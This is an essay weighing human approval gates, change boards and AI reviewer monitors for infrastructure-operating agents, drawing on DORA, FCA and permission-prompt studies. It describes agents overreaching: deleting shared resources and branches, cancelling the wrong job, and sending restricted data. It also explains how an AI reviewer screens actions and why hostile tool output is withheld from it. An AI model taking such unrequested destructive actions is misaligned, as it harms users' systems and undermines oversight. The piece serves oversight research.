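# Can policy-as-code replace human approval for AI agents that operate infrastructure?

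## Infrastructure changes, approval gates and agents

Infrastructure is the servers, databases, networks and access permissions that software needs to run, along with the configuration that ties them together. Operating it means keeping it working while constantly changing it. Engineers add servers when traffic grows, install security patches, open and close network routes, and delete unused resources. Production means the live systems that users depend on, as opposed to test systems. A mistake in production can take a shop offline or destroy its customer records, so many organisations want a second person to approve a change before it reaches production.

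AI agents have made that habit harder to sustain. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by issuing commands or calling tools, not only by writing text. Agents now do a good deal of operations work. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,300 across its own services, with over 35,000 incidents mitigated. One proposed substitute for human approval is policy-as-code, in which people write rules about permitted changes in a formal language, store and test them like software, and have a program enforce them. It is usually paired with staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small part of a system first and spreads only while measurements show no problems. The question is whether the two together can replace a person's approval.

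### How a change reaches production

Many teams now practise infrastructure as code. Instead of logging in to a server and typing commands, engineers describe the infrastructure they want in text files, and a tool works out how to make the real systems match. HashiCorp's Terraform is a widely used tool of this kind. After an engineer edits a file, for example to change the size of a server, the planning step reads the current state of the real systems, compares it with the files, and proposes the actions that would make the two match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes the resulting plan as a set of changes that create, update or destroy resources, which are single items such as a server or a database. Planning doesn't change the real systems; a separate step, apply, carries out the changes, and by default it asks for approval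 first.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar preview. AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* explains that engineers can use it to check whether an update would delete or replace a critical resource. But if somebody else changes the system after the preview, the update's effect may differ from what the reviewer saw, so HashiCorp tells teams to check the final plan again before applying it.

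Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent looks through usage records, edits the files and produces a plan with three actions. Two updates resize servers that have more disk than they use, and one deletion destroys a database that the agent believes is unused because no program has connected to it for thirty days. The plan accurately lists what will happen to each resource, but comparing files with servers can't show whether the company still needs the database.

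An agent can also send commands straight to the cloud provider without going through files. There is then no plan to read unless the agent or its tooling produces one.

### Who approves, and what they see

An approval gate is a point at which a change waits until someone other than its author approves it. The most formal version is the change advisory board (CAB), a committee that reviews other teams' changes before they reach production. The term comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. An ITIL glossary archived at CERN defines the board as a group that advises the manager in charge of changes on assessing, prioritising and scheduling them. Its members usually come from the IT organisation, the business and outside suppliers. But Karu (2023), who worked on the 2023 revision of the ITIL practices, wrote that the advisory board often "sadly and wrongly morphed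 into a Change Approval Board". The board described in the University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)* glossary, for example, meets weekly and approves changes of medium to high priority, risk or impact.

In peer review, a colleague who works on the same system approves a change, usually by reading the edited files before they take effect. DORA, the DevOps Research and Assessment programme now at Google Cloud, favours peer review over approval by outside boards, largely because of its own research into software teams. It advises teams to keep the comments and approvals in the platform where they develop the software.

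Agents brought a much finer gate, a prompt before each command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which users had to approve commands and file changes. Microsoft's *Run modes* gives an example from Azure SRE Agent, which looks after systems in Microsoft's cloud. The agent finds an application running slowly because of high memory use, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows Approve and Deny buttons. It needs approval only for infrastructure operations, so it can send an email without asking. AWS's equivalent, Ops Agent, proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for rollback (returning the system to its earlier state), and runs nothing until somebody agrees.

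These approvers see different things. A board would probably see the storage plan as an agenda item days before the change, and DORA warns that people so far removed from a change might not understand its implications. A colleague would see the line that destroys the database and might recognise the database's name. The person at a prompt would see one command at a time, in the middle of other work, and is often the person who gave the agent its task.

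### Standard, normal and emergency changes

AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* reproduces ITIL's definition of a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect a service, even indirectly. All three actions in the agent's plan meet this definition, but IT service management does not require the same scrutiny for each. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* sets out the usual distinction.

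A standard change is routine and low-risk and follows a documented procedure. It is pre-authorised, so it needs no new assessment each time. A normal change must be scheduled, assessed and authorised, with more assessment for riskier changes. ITIL 4 does not require a board even for these, and encourages organisations to delegate authorisation to peer reviewers or automated tests. An emergency change must happen as soon as possible, to end a major incident or fix a serious security vulnerability. It is approved quickly and fully reviewed afterwards.

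Resizing a server could be a standard change if the company has done it often and written the procedure down. Deleting a database would be a normal change at almost any company. Enlarging a disk would be an emergency change if the disk were about to fill up and stop the shop from taking orders.

The standard change is the established practice closest to policy-as-code, because a person approves a type of change once and later instances go through on that approval. AWS argues that automated tests and quick rollback can make standard some changes that organisations used to treat as normal. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a resource deployed automatically, with no human trigger, should not need a change ticket. For example, when a group of servers grows to meet demand, the group's settings stay under change control but the individual servers do not. Such a group acts only on conditions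 that engineers set beforehand, whereas an agent chooses its own actions, so applying the rule to agents needs further argument.

### The five jobs of a gate

Approving a change serves several purposes. NIST SP 800-53, the main US catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them with security and privacy in mind, document the decisions, keep records, and coordinate this work through a designated body. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces this text for cloud services selling to the US government. Together with the ITIL and DORA guidance, these requirements give an approval gate five purposes.

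The obvious purpose of an approval gate is to catch errors, meaning changes that will not do what their author expects. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy. In the storage example, a finance report that runs once a quarter may still use the database.

A gate also confirms that somebody wanted the change. Even if the database really is unused, a company that asked for lower storage costs may not have meant to give up the data. Anthropic describes similar cases, adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name. In another, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent began deleting the shared copies, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. NIST's discussion of change control, in the Center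 for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, accordingly lists the justification of a change separately from its testing.

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make and approve a change. According to DORA, its purpose is to ensure that no individual controls a process from end to end, which guards against fraud as well as mistakes. NIST has a stricter option, dual authorisation, for components that an organisation selects. It is unclear how well an approval prompt separates duties when the person who instructed the agent also clicks Approve.

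Teams also need to coordinate, because two changes can each be correct and still conflict. Another team might be copying data off one of the two servers on the night the agent resizes it. Metro State University's guide includes a shared change schedule for this reason, and DORA recommends that boards give up detailed review but still handle notification and coordination.

Finally, a gate records who is responsible for each change. Compliance managers typically need evidence that someone with authority approved it, and if the deleted database turns out to matter, the company will want to know who approved the deletion.

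A gate can do one of these jobs well and another badly. A reviewer who clicks Approve without reading the change leaves a complete record of the approval but catches no errors. A board that meets weekly might miss most errors and still keep teams' changes from conflicting.

### Why sign-off on every action becomes impractical

The first problem with human approval is the number of actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day through permission prompts, and users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But reading two hundred prompts carefully, at thirty seconds each, would take an hour and forty minutes.

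People are less involved in agents' actions when tasks are complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls, the individual actions that agents take, by customers building on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway.

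The speed of agents makes this problem worse. AWS quotes one customer, the bank Banco Bmg, as saying its agent can investigate more than 350 production incidents a day, or about one every four minutes. Investigating an incident doesn't change the infrastructure, but if a tenth of those investigations led to a proposed fix, a board that met weekly would have about 245 proposals to review at each meeting. According to AWS's guidance on change management, when a process is overloaded in this way, changes wait or reviewers miss important details.

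Much of the work runs with nobody watching. In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for around 45 seconds without interruption, but its longest stretches had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. By August, Anthropic was describing agents left running for hours. AWS lets customers build agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event, which can happen at any hour. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* listed Review, the mode with the two buttons, as the default for incident response plans. By June, the default was Autonomous, in which the agent acts first and reports afterwards.

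Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents, whatever the default, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. To reduce the number of approvals, Microsoft suggests running the agent in Review for two to four weeks, seeing which actions people consistently approve, and switching those to Autonomous. Those actions in effect become standard changes.

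### The argument for dropping the signature

The case for going further, and removing sign-off on individual changes altogether, rests on four premises:

1. Approval gates catch few bad changes.
2. People can write much of what gates should catch as rules that a program checks.
3. Staged rollout contains much of what the rules miss.
4. Accountability survives without a signature on each change.

Therefore rules and staged rollout can replace sign-off on each change.

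The fewer bad changes approval gates stop in practice, the less rules and staged rollout have to achieve to replace them. Let *g* be the share of bad changes that a gate stops, *r* the share that rules stop, and *c* the share of the remainder that staged rollout contains before they do serious harm. Rules and rollout do at least as well as the gate when (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) ≤ 1 − *g*. For illustration, if rules stopped half of all bad changes and rollout contained half of the rest, a quarter would get through, and a gate would have to stop more than three quarters to do better.

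This sum counts all bad changes equally, but one lost database can cost more than a hundred badly sized servers, so the inequality has to hold for expensive mistakes as well as on average. Many organisations also use approval gates, rules and staged rollout together. For them, the relevant figure is the number of bad changes a person stops that the rules and staged rollout would have let through.

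Catching errors is only one of the five jobs. The premise about accountability has to cover two more, recording who is responsible and separating duties. There is no separate premise for the other two, confirming that somebody wanted a change and keeping teams from making conflicting changes, so the rules would have to do most of that work.

The conclusion also keeps people involved in operations. They would still write the rules, approve amendments and decide how fast a rollout spreads, but they would no longer decide on each change. If the rules permitted the agent's plan, the agent would delete the database without anyone having looked at the plan.

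## Whether change advisory boards prevent failures

The premise that approval gates catch few bad changes is easiest to test on change advisory boards, because researchers have compared organisations with and without them. Most of the evidence comes from DORA's surveys of people who build and run software, and the UK's financial regulator has added records of about a million changes. This evidence makes it likely that boards slow delivery considerably and doubtful that they prevent many failures. But nobody in this research counted the bad changes that a board stopped, and some of the best-known figures measure something other than failures.

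### DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2019

The surveys measure throughput and stability. Throughput covers how often an organisation releases changes to production and how long a finished change takes to get there (the lead time). Stability covers how quickly the organisation restores service after a failure and what share of its changes cause an incident or need repair (the change failure rate). The change failure rate is the most relevant measure for judging whether approval gates prevent failures.

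Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which DORA's founders worked on, surveyed more than 9,200 people about DevOps, the movement to have developers and operations staff work together. Performance was lower where an outside body such as a change board had to approve releases, and higher where teams relied on peer review. External approval greatly reduced throughput, did not affect restore times and had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". In Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014), co-author Jez Humble compared boards with peer review of code, not with having no review.

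The 2014 survey was meant to count the change failure rate as part of performance, but left it out because it didn't correlate significantly with the other performance measures. The failure rate also didn't correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing, which the survey's report recommends. The survey may therefore have been unable to detect an effect of change advisory boards on failures.

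*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) drew on four years of these surveys, with over 23,000 responses. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of online notes on the book, teams that needed outside approval for every change performed worse, teams that needed it only for high-risk changes performed neither better nor worse, and teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better. Yates, in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, quotes the book as finding no correlation between external approval and the change failure rate, and as calling such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

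DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* added almost 1,000 respondents and looked at approval more closely. The researchers built one score for heavyweight approval, in which a board or senior manager outside the team must approve significant changes, and another for how clearly people understood the approval process. Respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, DORA's top group. The researchers also tested directly whether more formal approval went with a lower change failure rate and found no evidence that it did.

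### Differences between the publications

These publications agree less than people who cite them tend to suggest. In 2014, external approval made no difference to restore times, but in the passage Yates quotes from the book, it was associated with worse restore times. An early chapter of the book lists having a board among the factors that did not predict performance, yet in the next chapter, Forsgren and colleagues write that boards correlate negatively with both speed and stability.

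One sentence in the 2019 report appears to favour boards, probably because of loose wording. It says earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that organisations with boards had fewer failures. But it cites the 2014 report, which described the effect as negligible. The 2019 report most likely uses "negatively correlated" to mean "bad for". The book also uses the phrase this way when it describes external approval as negatively correlated with lead time, which would literally mean that boards speed changes up.

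The findings on risky changes also differ, and the difference is unresolved. According to the notes on the book, requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. But the 2019 definition of heavyweight approval refers to "significant" changes, and that kind of approval was associated with low performance. The two groups of respondents may have meant different things by "high-risk" and "significant". This matters for agents because a company might want to drop the board for changes to server sizes but keep it for deleting databases.

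All three publications report that external approval slows delivery, and none of the surveys found that it substantially reduces failures. The stronger claim that boards cause failures rests mainly on the 2019 report.

### What the survey figures measure

The figure of 2.6 partly reflects time spent waiting for approval. DORA sorted respondents into performance groups using deployment frequency, lead time, restore time and failure rate together. Lead time runs from when a developer commits code to when it works in production, including the board's deliberation, so a slow board lengthens it almost by definition. Low performers also reported far more failures, typically 46 to 60% of changes, against 15% or less in the other groups. But the 2.6 figure is for membership of the low-performing group, so we can't tell from it which of the four measures the board affected.

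The figure of 1.8 has a similar problem. DORA defines a clear process as one where people feel confident of getting changes approved in a timely manner, so it isn't surprising that they also deliver quickly.

The direct test on failures avoids this circularity, but it measured failure rates coarsely. DORA recorded the change failure rate in six bands, and the best band ran from 0 to 15%. A company whose board had halved its failure rate from 12% to 6% would therefore have given the same answer. The result is reasonable evidence that boards don't greatly reduce failures in organisations where half of all changes fail, but much weaker evidence about organisations that were already fairly reliable.

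Causation could also run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. A company where 40% of changes fail might set up a board and see the rate drop to 30%. A later survey would compare it with a company that never needed a board and has a failure rate of 10%. The board would look harmful although it had prevented a quarter of the failures. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish this history from one in which the board caused the failures. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren and colleagues say that they did no causal analysis because they lacked the data for it, though they use words such as "drives" and "impacts" for relationships that their theory predicted.

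The respondents were not a random sample either. DORA publicised the 2019 survey through mailing lists and social media and asked readers to pass it on, and it acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to teams familiar with DevOps. People on such teams tend to dislike boards. Company size also complicates the result, because organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and DORA suspects both their heavy processes and their tightly connected systems. The researchers controlled for size, but the link between change approval and delivery performance was still statistically less certain than most links in their model, passing the 5% significance threshold where most passed 0.1%.

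Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* supports the same conclusion as DORA's work and shares many of its weaknesses. Firms at an advanced stage of adopting DevOps were nearly three times as likely as beginners to have highly effective change management. Firms with the most effective change management relied on automated testing and deployment, and on less rigid, much less manual approval. Both publishers sell automation tools, and firms that have automated their releases differ from beginners in many ways besides how they approve changes.

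Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, made much the same complaint about the book. He warned that surveys capture subjective perceptions and said he would have more confidence in the results once other teams had confirmed them using different approaches.

### Delay, batches and failures

According to DORA, change advisory boards could lead to more failures by delaying changes. A board that meets weekly can hold up a change for most of a week. Yates, writing for a company that sells deployment software, gives the example of a change that takes an hour to write and then waits up to 40 working hours. Developers keep working in the meantime, so finished changes accumulate and go out together in one large release. Large releases fail more often and do more damage when they fail. Managers respond by demanding more approvals, which lengthens the delay again in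 what DORA calls a vicious cycle. In the 2019 survey, DORA's researchers reported that the data supported their hypothesis that more approvals go with slower processes, larger and less frequent releases, and more failures.

Some of this effect is arithmetic. Suppose each change has an independent 2% chance of causing a failure. If a team releases twenty changes separately, it should expect 2% of its releases to fail. If it releases all twenty together, the chance of at least one bad change is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The failure rate per release is more than sixteen times as high, but the average number of bad changes is 0.4 either way. DORA asked what percentage of changes "to production or released to users" cause trouble, so a respondent who counts releases will report a much higher figure after batching even if the changes are no worse.

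Batching can do real harm when changes interfere with each other, and twenty changes contain 190 pairs that might. It also makes outages harder to diagnose, because engineers must work out which of the twenty changes was responsible. If they undo the whole release, they lose nineteen good changes along with the bad one. Yates points out that people also review large sets of changes less carefully, and that a board working through a week's backlog may ask only whether each change will cause downtime and whether it has a rollback plan.

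If external approval enlarges batches, and larger batches cause failures, organisations with external approval should have noticeably higher failure rates. In 2014 and in *Accelerate*, they did not. This counts slightly in favour of boards, which may have prevented roughly as many failures as the larger batches added, but measurement too coarse to detect either effect would explain it equally well. If boards did prevent some failures, the lesson would be to keep the scrutiny and remove the wait, which is close to what DORA recommends.

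An agent's plan can go out of date while it waits for approval, but the delay can also help when an action is hard to undo. If an agent plans to delete a database that seems unused, for example, a week in the queue might be long enough for the finance team to run its quarterly report and for someone to notice that the database is still in use.

### A million changes at British financial firms

The best available check on the surveys is *Implementing Technology Change*, a review that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in February 2021. It analysed about a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Each firm made an average of 35,000, according to King in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. The FCA also used questionnaires and workshops, but the review relies mainly on counts of changes and incidents, which are more reliable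 than people's estimates of how often things go wrong.

Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the main results:

| Type of change | Share causing an incident | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% | 13,767 |
| Major changes | 3.8% | 2,600 |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% | not given |

Major changes, those with high risk or high impact, made up 7 or 8% of all changes and caused 19% of the incidents. Judging by the figures, there were about 68,000 major changes.

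Failed changes also tended to cause more severe incidents than other problems did. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports the regulator's finding that change activity was the root cause of 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

Change advisory boards (CABs) were one of the main controls on major changes, but they approved over 90% of those they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none in all of 2019. *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021) quotes the FCA as saying this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". Johnston, whose employer sells software for automating such controls, goes much further and calls boards "risk theatre". Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA also offered another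 explanation, that boards may act more as flight control than as assurance, keeping changes from interfering with each other.

*Implementing Technology Change* (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021) reports that the most consistent threat to a successful change was dependence on other projects.

Most firms told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess risks and approve major changes. In *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021), Osborne Clarke suspects response bias, since the regulator's wider findings didn't support that confidence. DORA's respondents may also be biased when they describe processes they dislike.

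Major changes that went to a board failed more often than emergency changes, which can bypass the usual assurance. The riskiness of the major changes may partly explain this, since firms send changes to boards because they are risky. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that workshop participants told the FCA that major changes fail because they are complex and hard to break into smaller pieces. The regulator suggested that emergency changes may do well because people are more alert to risk when they make them. Without knowing how the same major changes would have fared without a board, we can't tell whether boards raised or lowered their 3.8% failure rate.

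The review does support DORA on batch size. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than those with longer release cycles. Moyle and colleagues note, however, that the firms that released often also used more cloud services and depended less on old technology, which was itself linked to failed changes. The review also found that firms whose formal governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones.

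### What a 90% approval rate can tell us

An approval rate of just over 90% doesn't prove that boards approve changes without scrutiny, as critics claim. Only 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. If the rate among proposals were similar, a board that stopped every bad change and nothing else would approve about 96% of them, so the actual approval rate is, if anything, on the strict side.

A little algebra shows how wide the range of possibilities is. Let *x* be the share of proposals that boards reject and *b* the share of rejected proposals that would have caused an incident. Assume that boards saw all the major changes, so that 3.8% of the approved ones failed. Then the share of bad changes that boards stopped by rejecting them, the *g* of the original argument, is

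*g* = *xb* / (*xb* + 0.038(1 − *x*)).

If boards rejected 10% of proposals, which is the most that the FCA's figure allows, the result depends almost entirely on how well they chose:

| Share of rejected proposals that were bad (*b*) | Share of bad changes stopped (*g*) |
|---|---|
| 3.8% (no better than chance) | 10% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 75% |

At the firms where boards rejected nothing, *g* is zero. The FCA's data are therefore compatible with boards having stopped anywhere from none to about three quarters of bad changes. The upper end probably deserves little weight, since it requires a board that never rejected a sound proposal, but the published figures don't rule out the values in between.

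Counting rejections also misses changes that never reached a vote. An engineer who knows that the board will ask for a rollback plan may write one beforehand and discover that the change can't be rolled back. A manager may withdraw a proposal after an awkward conversation before the meeting. If this happened reliably, the board would prevent failures without rejecting anything, and its record would look the same as that of a board nobody takes seriously. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare first drafts of proposals with the approved versions, or let randomly selected changes skip the board and see how they fared. DORA and the FCA did neither.

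It is uncertain how much of this deterrent effect would carry over to agents, since they don't dread being questioned by a board. A team could instruct an agent to write a rollback plan before every change, but the plan would then result from the instruction rather than the board, and a program could check that the plan exists without a board meeting.

### Peer review and automation instead of a board

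DORA still prefers that people review every change, either while two colleagues write it together or before it is merged into the main copy of the code. Forsgren and colleagues argue that this peer review also satisfies separation of duties, because the reviewer had no part in writing the change. Automated tests and monitoring then check for problems the reviewer missed.

The automated half of the recommendation is close to policy-as-code. Harness' *Change advisory board really needed* quotes the proposal in *Accelerate* for a deployment pipeline (the automated steps that carry a change to production) that can "detect and reject bad changes", including changes to infrastructure and databases. In an example from the 2019 report, a company can block any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set threshold, even if a colleague has already approved it. The rule is an additional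 check and does not replace human review.

Yates suggests a similar arrangement for companies that already have a board. A change could skip the board meeting if the team has kept its recent failures within an agreed limit, an automated pipeline deploys the change, a teammate has reviewed it, and it has passed its tests. A program could check all four conditions, though one of them is that a person has reviewed the change.

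DORA also advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and review them more closely. Under that advice, deleting the database would get more attention than it does now, when it may be one of thirty items on a weekly agenda.

The research on boards therefore supports the first premise only for reviewers who are far from the work. It provides little evidence against review by a colleague who knows the system, and peer review was among the five best predictors of performance in the 2014 survey. The closest thing to evidence for dropping review altogether is the comparison in *Accelerate*, where teams with no approval process also performed well. Those teams knew their own systems, unlike an agent new to a database, and would have to repair whatever they broke. They had also chosen to work without approval, or had managers who trusted them to, so they were probably not typical.

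More recent DORA surveys link AI adoption to less stable software delivery. In its 2024 report, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. By 2025, greater adoption was associated with higher throughput, but delivery was still less stable. These are also survey correlations, and they mostly concern people using AI to write software, not agents operating infrastructure on their own.

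In 2024, DORA suggested batch size as an explanation. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code quickly, so people put more into each change, and larger changes are riskier. If that is right, large batches can occur even without a slow approval board. An agent can propose forty changes in a single plan within minutes. A company that abolished its board to get smaller releases would also need to limit how much an agent may change at once.

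## How well people and AI reviewers catch dangerous agent actions

An agent's permission prompt is easier to test than a change board, because a researcher can plant a dangerous command and record who stops it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test comparing people with an AI reviewer, a model that judges whether another agent's action should go ahead. People stopped about one in seven planted commands, while the AI reviewer stopped almost nine in ten. But other studies found that people do much better in short sessions where they can see what an action would lead to, and that the AI reviewer does much worse when the user's instructions are vague.

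### One planted command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, the AI reviewer in Claude Code, on the same commands.

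The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of all permission prompts, dangerous or not. The comparison is rough because testers and ordinary users are different groups, but it suggests that after fifty prompts the testers barely distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones. Part of the decline could reflect who reached fifty prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

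### What a person adds to the AI reviewer

Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

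A team using both would have caught 943 commands, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have had to answer every prompt in about 175 sessions to stop one more dangerous command.

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had nothing to do with the model's, they should have caught about 16, or 13.6%. The commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people too, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that each would catch what the other missed.

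The share of bad changes that a gate stops, *g* in the original argument, is therefore 0.136 for people in this experiment. To match them, rules and staged rollout together would need to stop or contain only 13.6% of bad changes. A company that would otherwise use an AI reviewer should instead compare rules and rollout with the AI reviewer's 89%.

### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, found it easy to believe that auto mode beats constant approval prompts. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

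The testers also didn't own the code or the systems, and an engineer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers in the text but as developers in a chart, so it is hard to tell how many had operated infrastructure.

The commands were obviously dangerous, which makes the human result look worse, because people approved things that hardly anyone should approve. It probably also makes the AI reviewer look better, because it could recognise the danger from the text alone. By contrast, deleting the database in the storage example is dangerous only if somebody still needs the data, and the command's wording doesn't show that. A colleague might remember the quarterly finance report, but the testers had no such knowledge of the study's environment, so the experiment couldn't measure the main advantage that an owner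 has.

Anthropic also gave no figure for harmless commands that auto mode blocked in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's separate data on false alarms, discussed below, make it unlikely that auto mode blocks indiscriminately in everyday work.

### Approval habits

Users' 97% approval rate for prompts is weak evidence of carelessness, for the same reason as the change boards' 90%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at OpenAI that approved 99.1% of the actions that reached it in internal use, so a high approval rate doesn't require a bored reviewer.

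By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, for example by allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script can look routine even when the script deletes files.

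Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that approving requests loses the speed they wanted from an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

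### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code can also propose a plan for a whole task and wait for approval before starting. The plan describes the intended work, unlike a Terraform plan, which lists computed resource changes. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of individual commands, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

Some of the gap arises because one plan can cover work that would generate dozens of prompts. If a person had a 3% chance of rejecting each prompt independently, the chance of at least one rejection in a task with sixteen prompts would be 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, since no work has started, and many rejections probably mean that the user wanted a different approach. We therefore can't infer from the 39% how many dangerous plans people catch.

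I still think the difference matters for deciding what to show people, because the two questions call on different knowledge.

Someone who set a task can usually tell whether a plan describes the work they wanted, but they may be unable to judge whether a long shell command is safe. In the storage example, the user would have a fair chance of remembering the finance report if a short plan mentioned deleting an unused database. They would be less likely to remember it when approving the fortieth command of the afternoon. Plan approval can still miss the deletion, because an agent may decide on it only after the work has begun.

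### When people do better

Two independent experiments found much higher detection rates than Anthropic did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve agent requests each. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent later asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

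Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the bad requests. The rate fell to 43% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps. When a fourth version presented the same facts as a statement of what the action would do, volunteers approved 24%, though the data are also compatible with no difference between the log and the statement. From the ordinary prompt to the statement, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

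Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading bank transactions. People who reviewed each action by hand blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. One of these was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many may have wanted. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

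| Study | Bad actions shown | Bad actions people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequences | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1 per session | 14% |

People did best where bad actions were common and sessions were short. The studies also differed in their tasks, participants and definitions of a bad action, so the table can't prove that rarity caused the difference. But supervising an agent in production is much closer to the conditions in the last row, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

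### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to a model for review. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, are on a fixed allowlist and run immediately. Actions covered by the user's own narrow rules also run immediately, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, edits to files inside the project folder also ran without review, because people can inspect and reverse them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions went to the model.

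The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it rereads the same material and reasons through it before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to intervene.

The reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't influence the reviewer's decision for the worse, and leaves out the output because it may contain hostile instructions. The reviewer performed worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions when it also received the explanations and tool output. It missed the fewest overreaching actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly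 requested.

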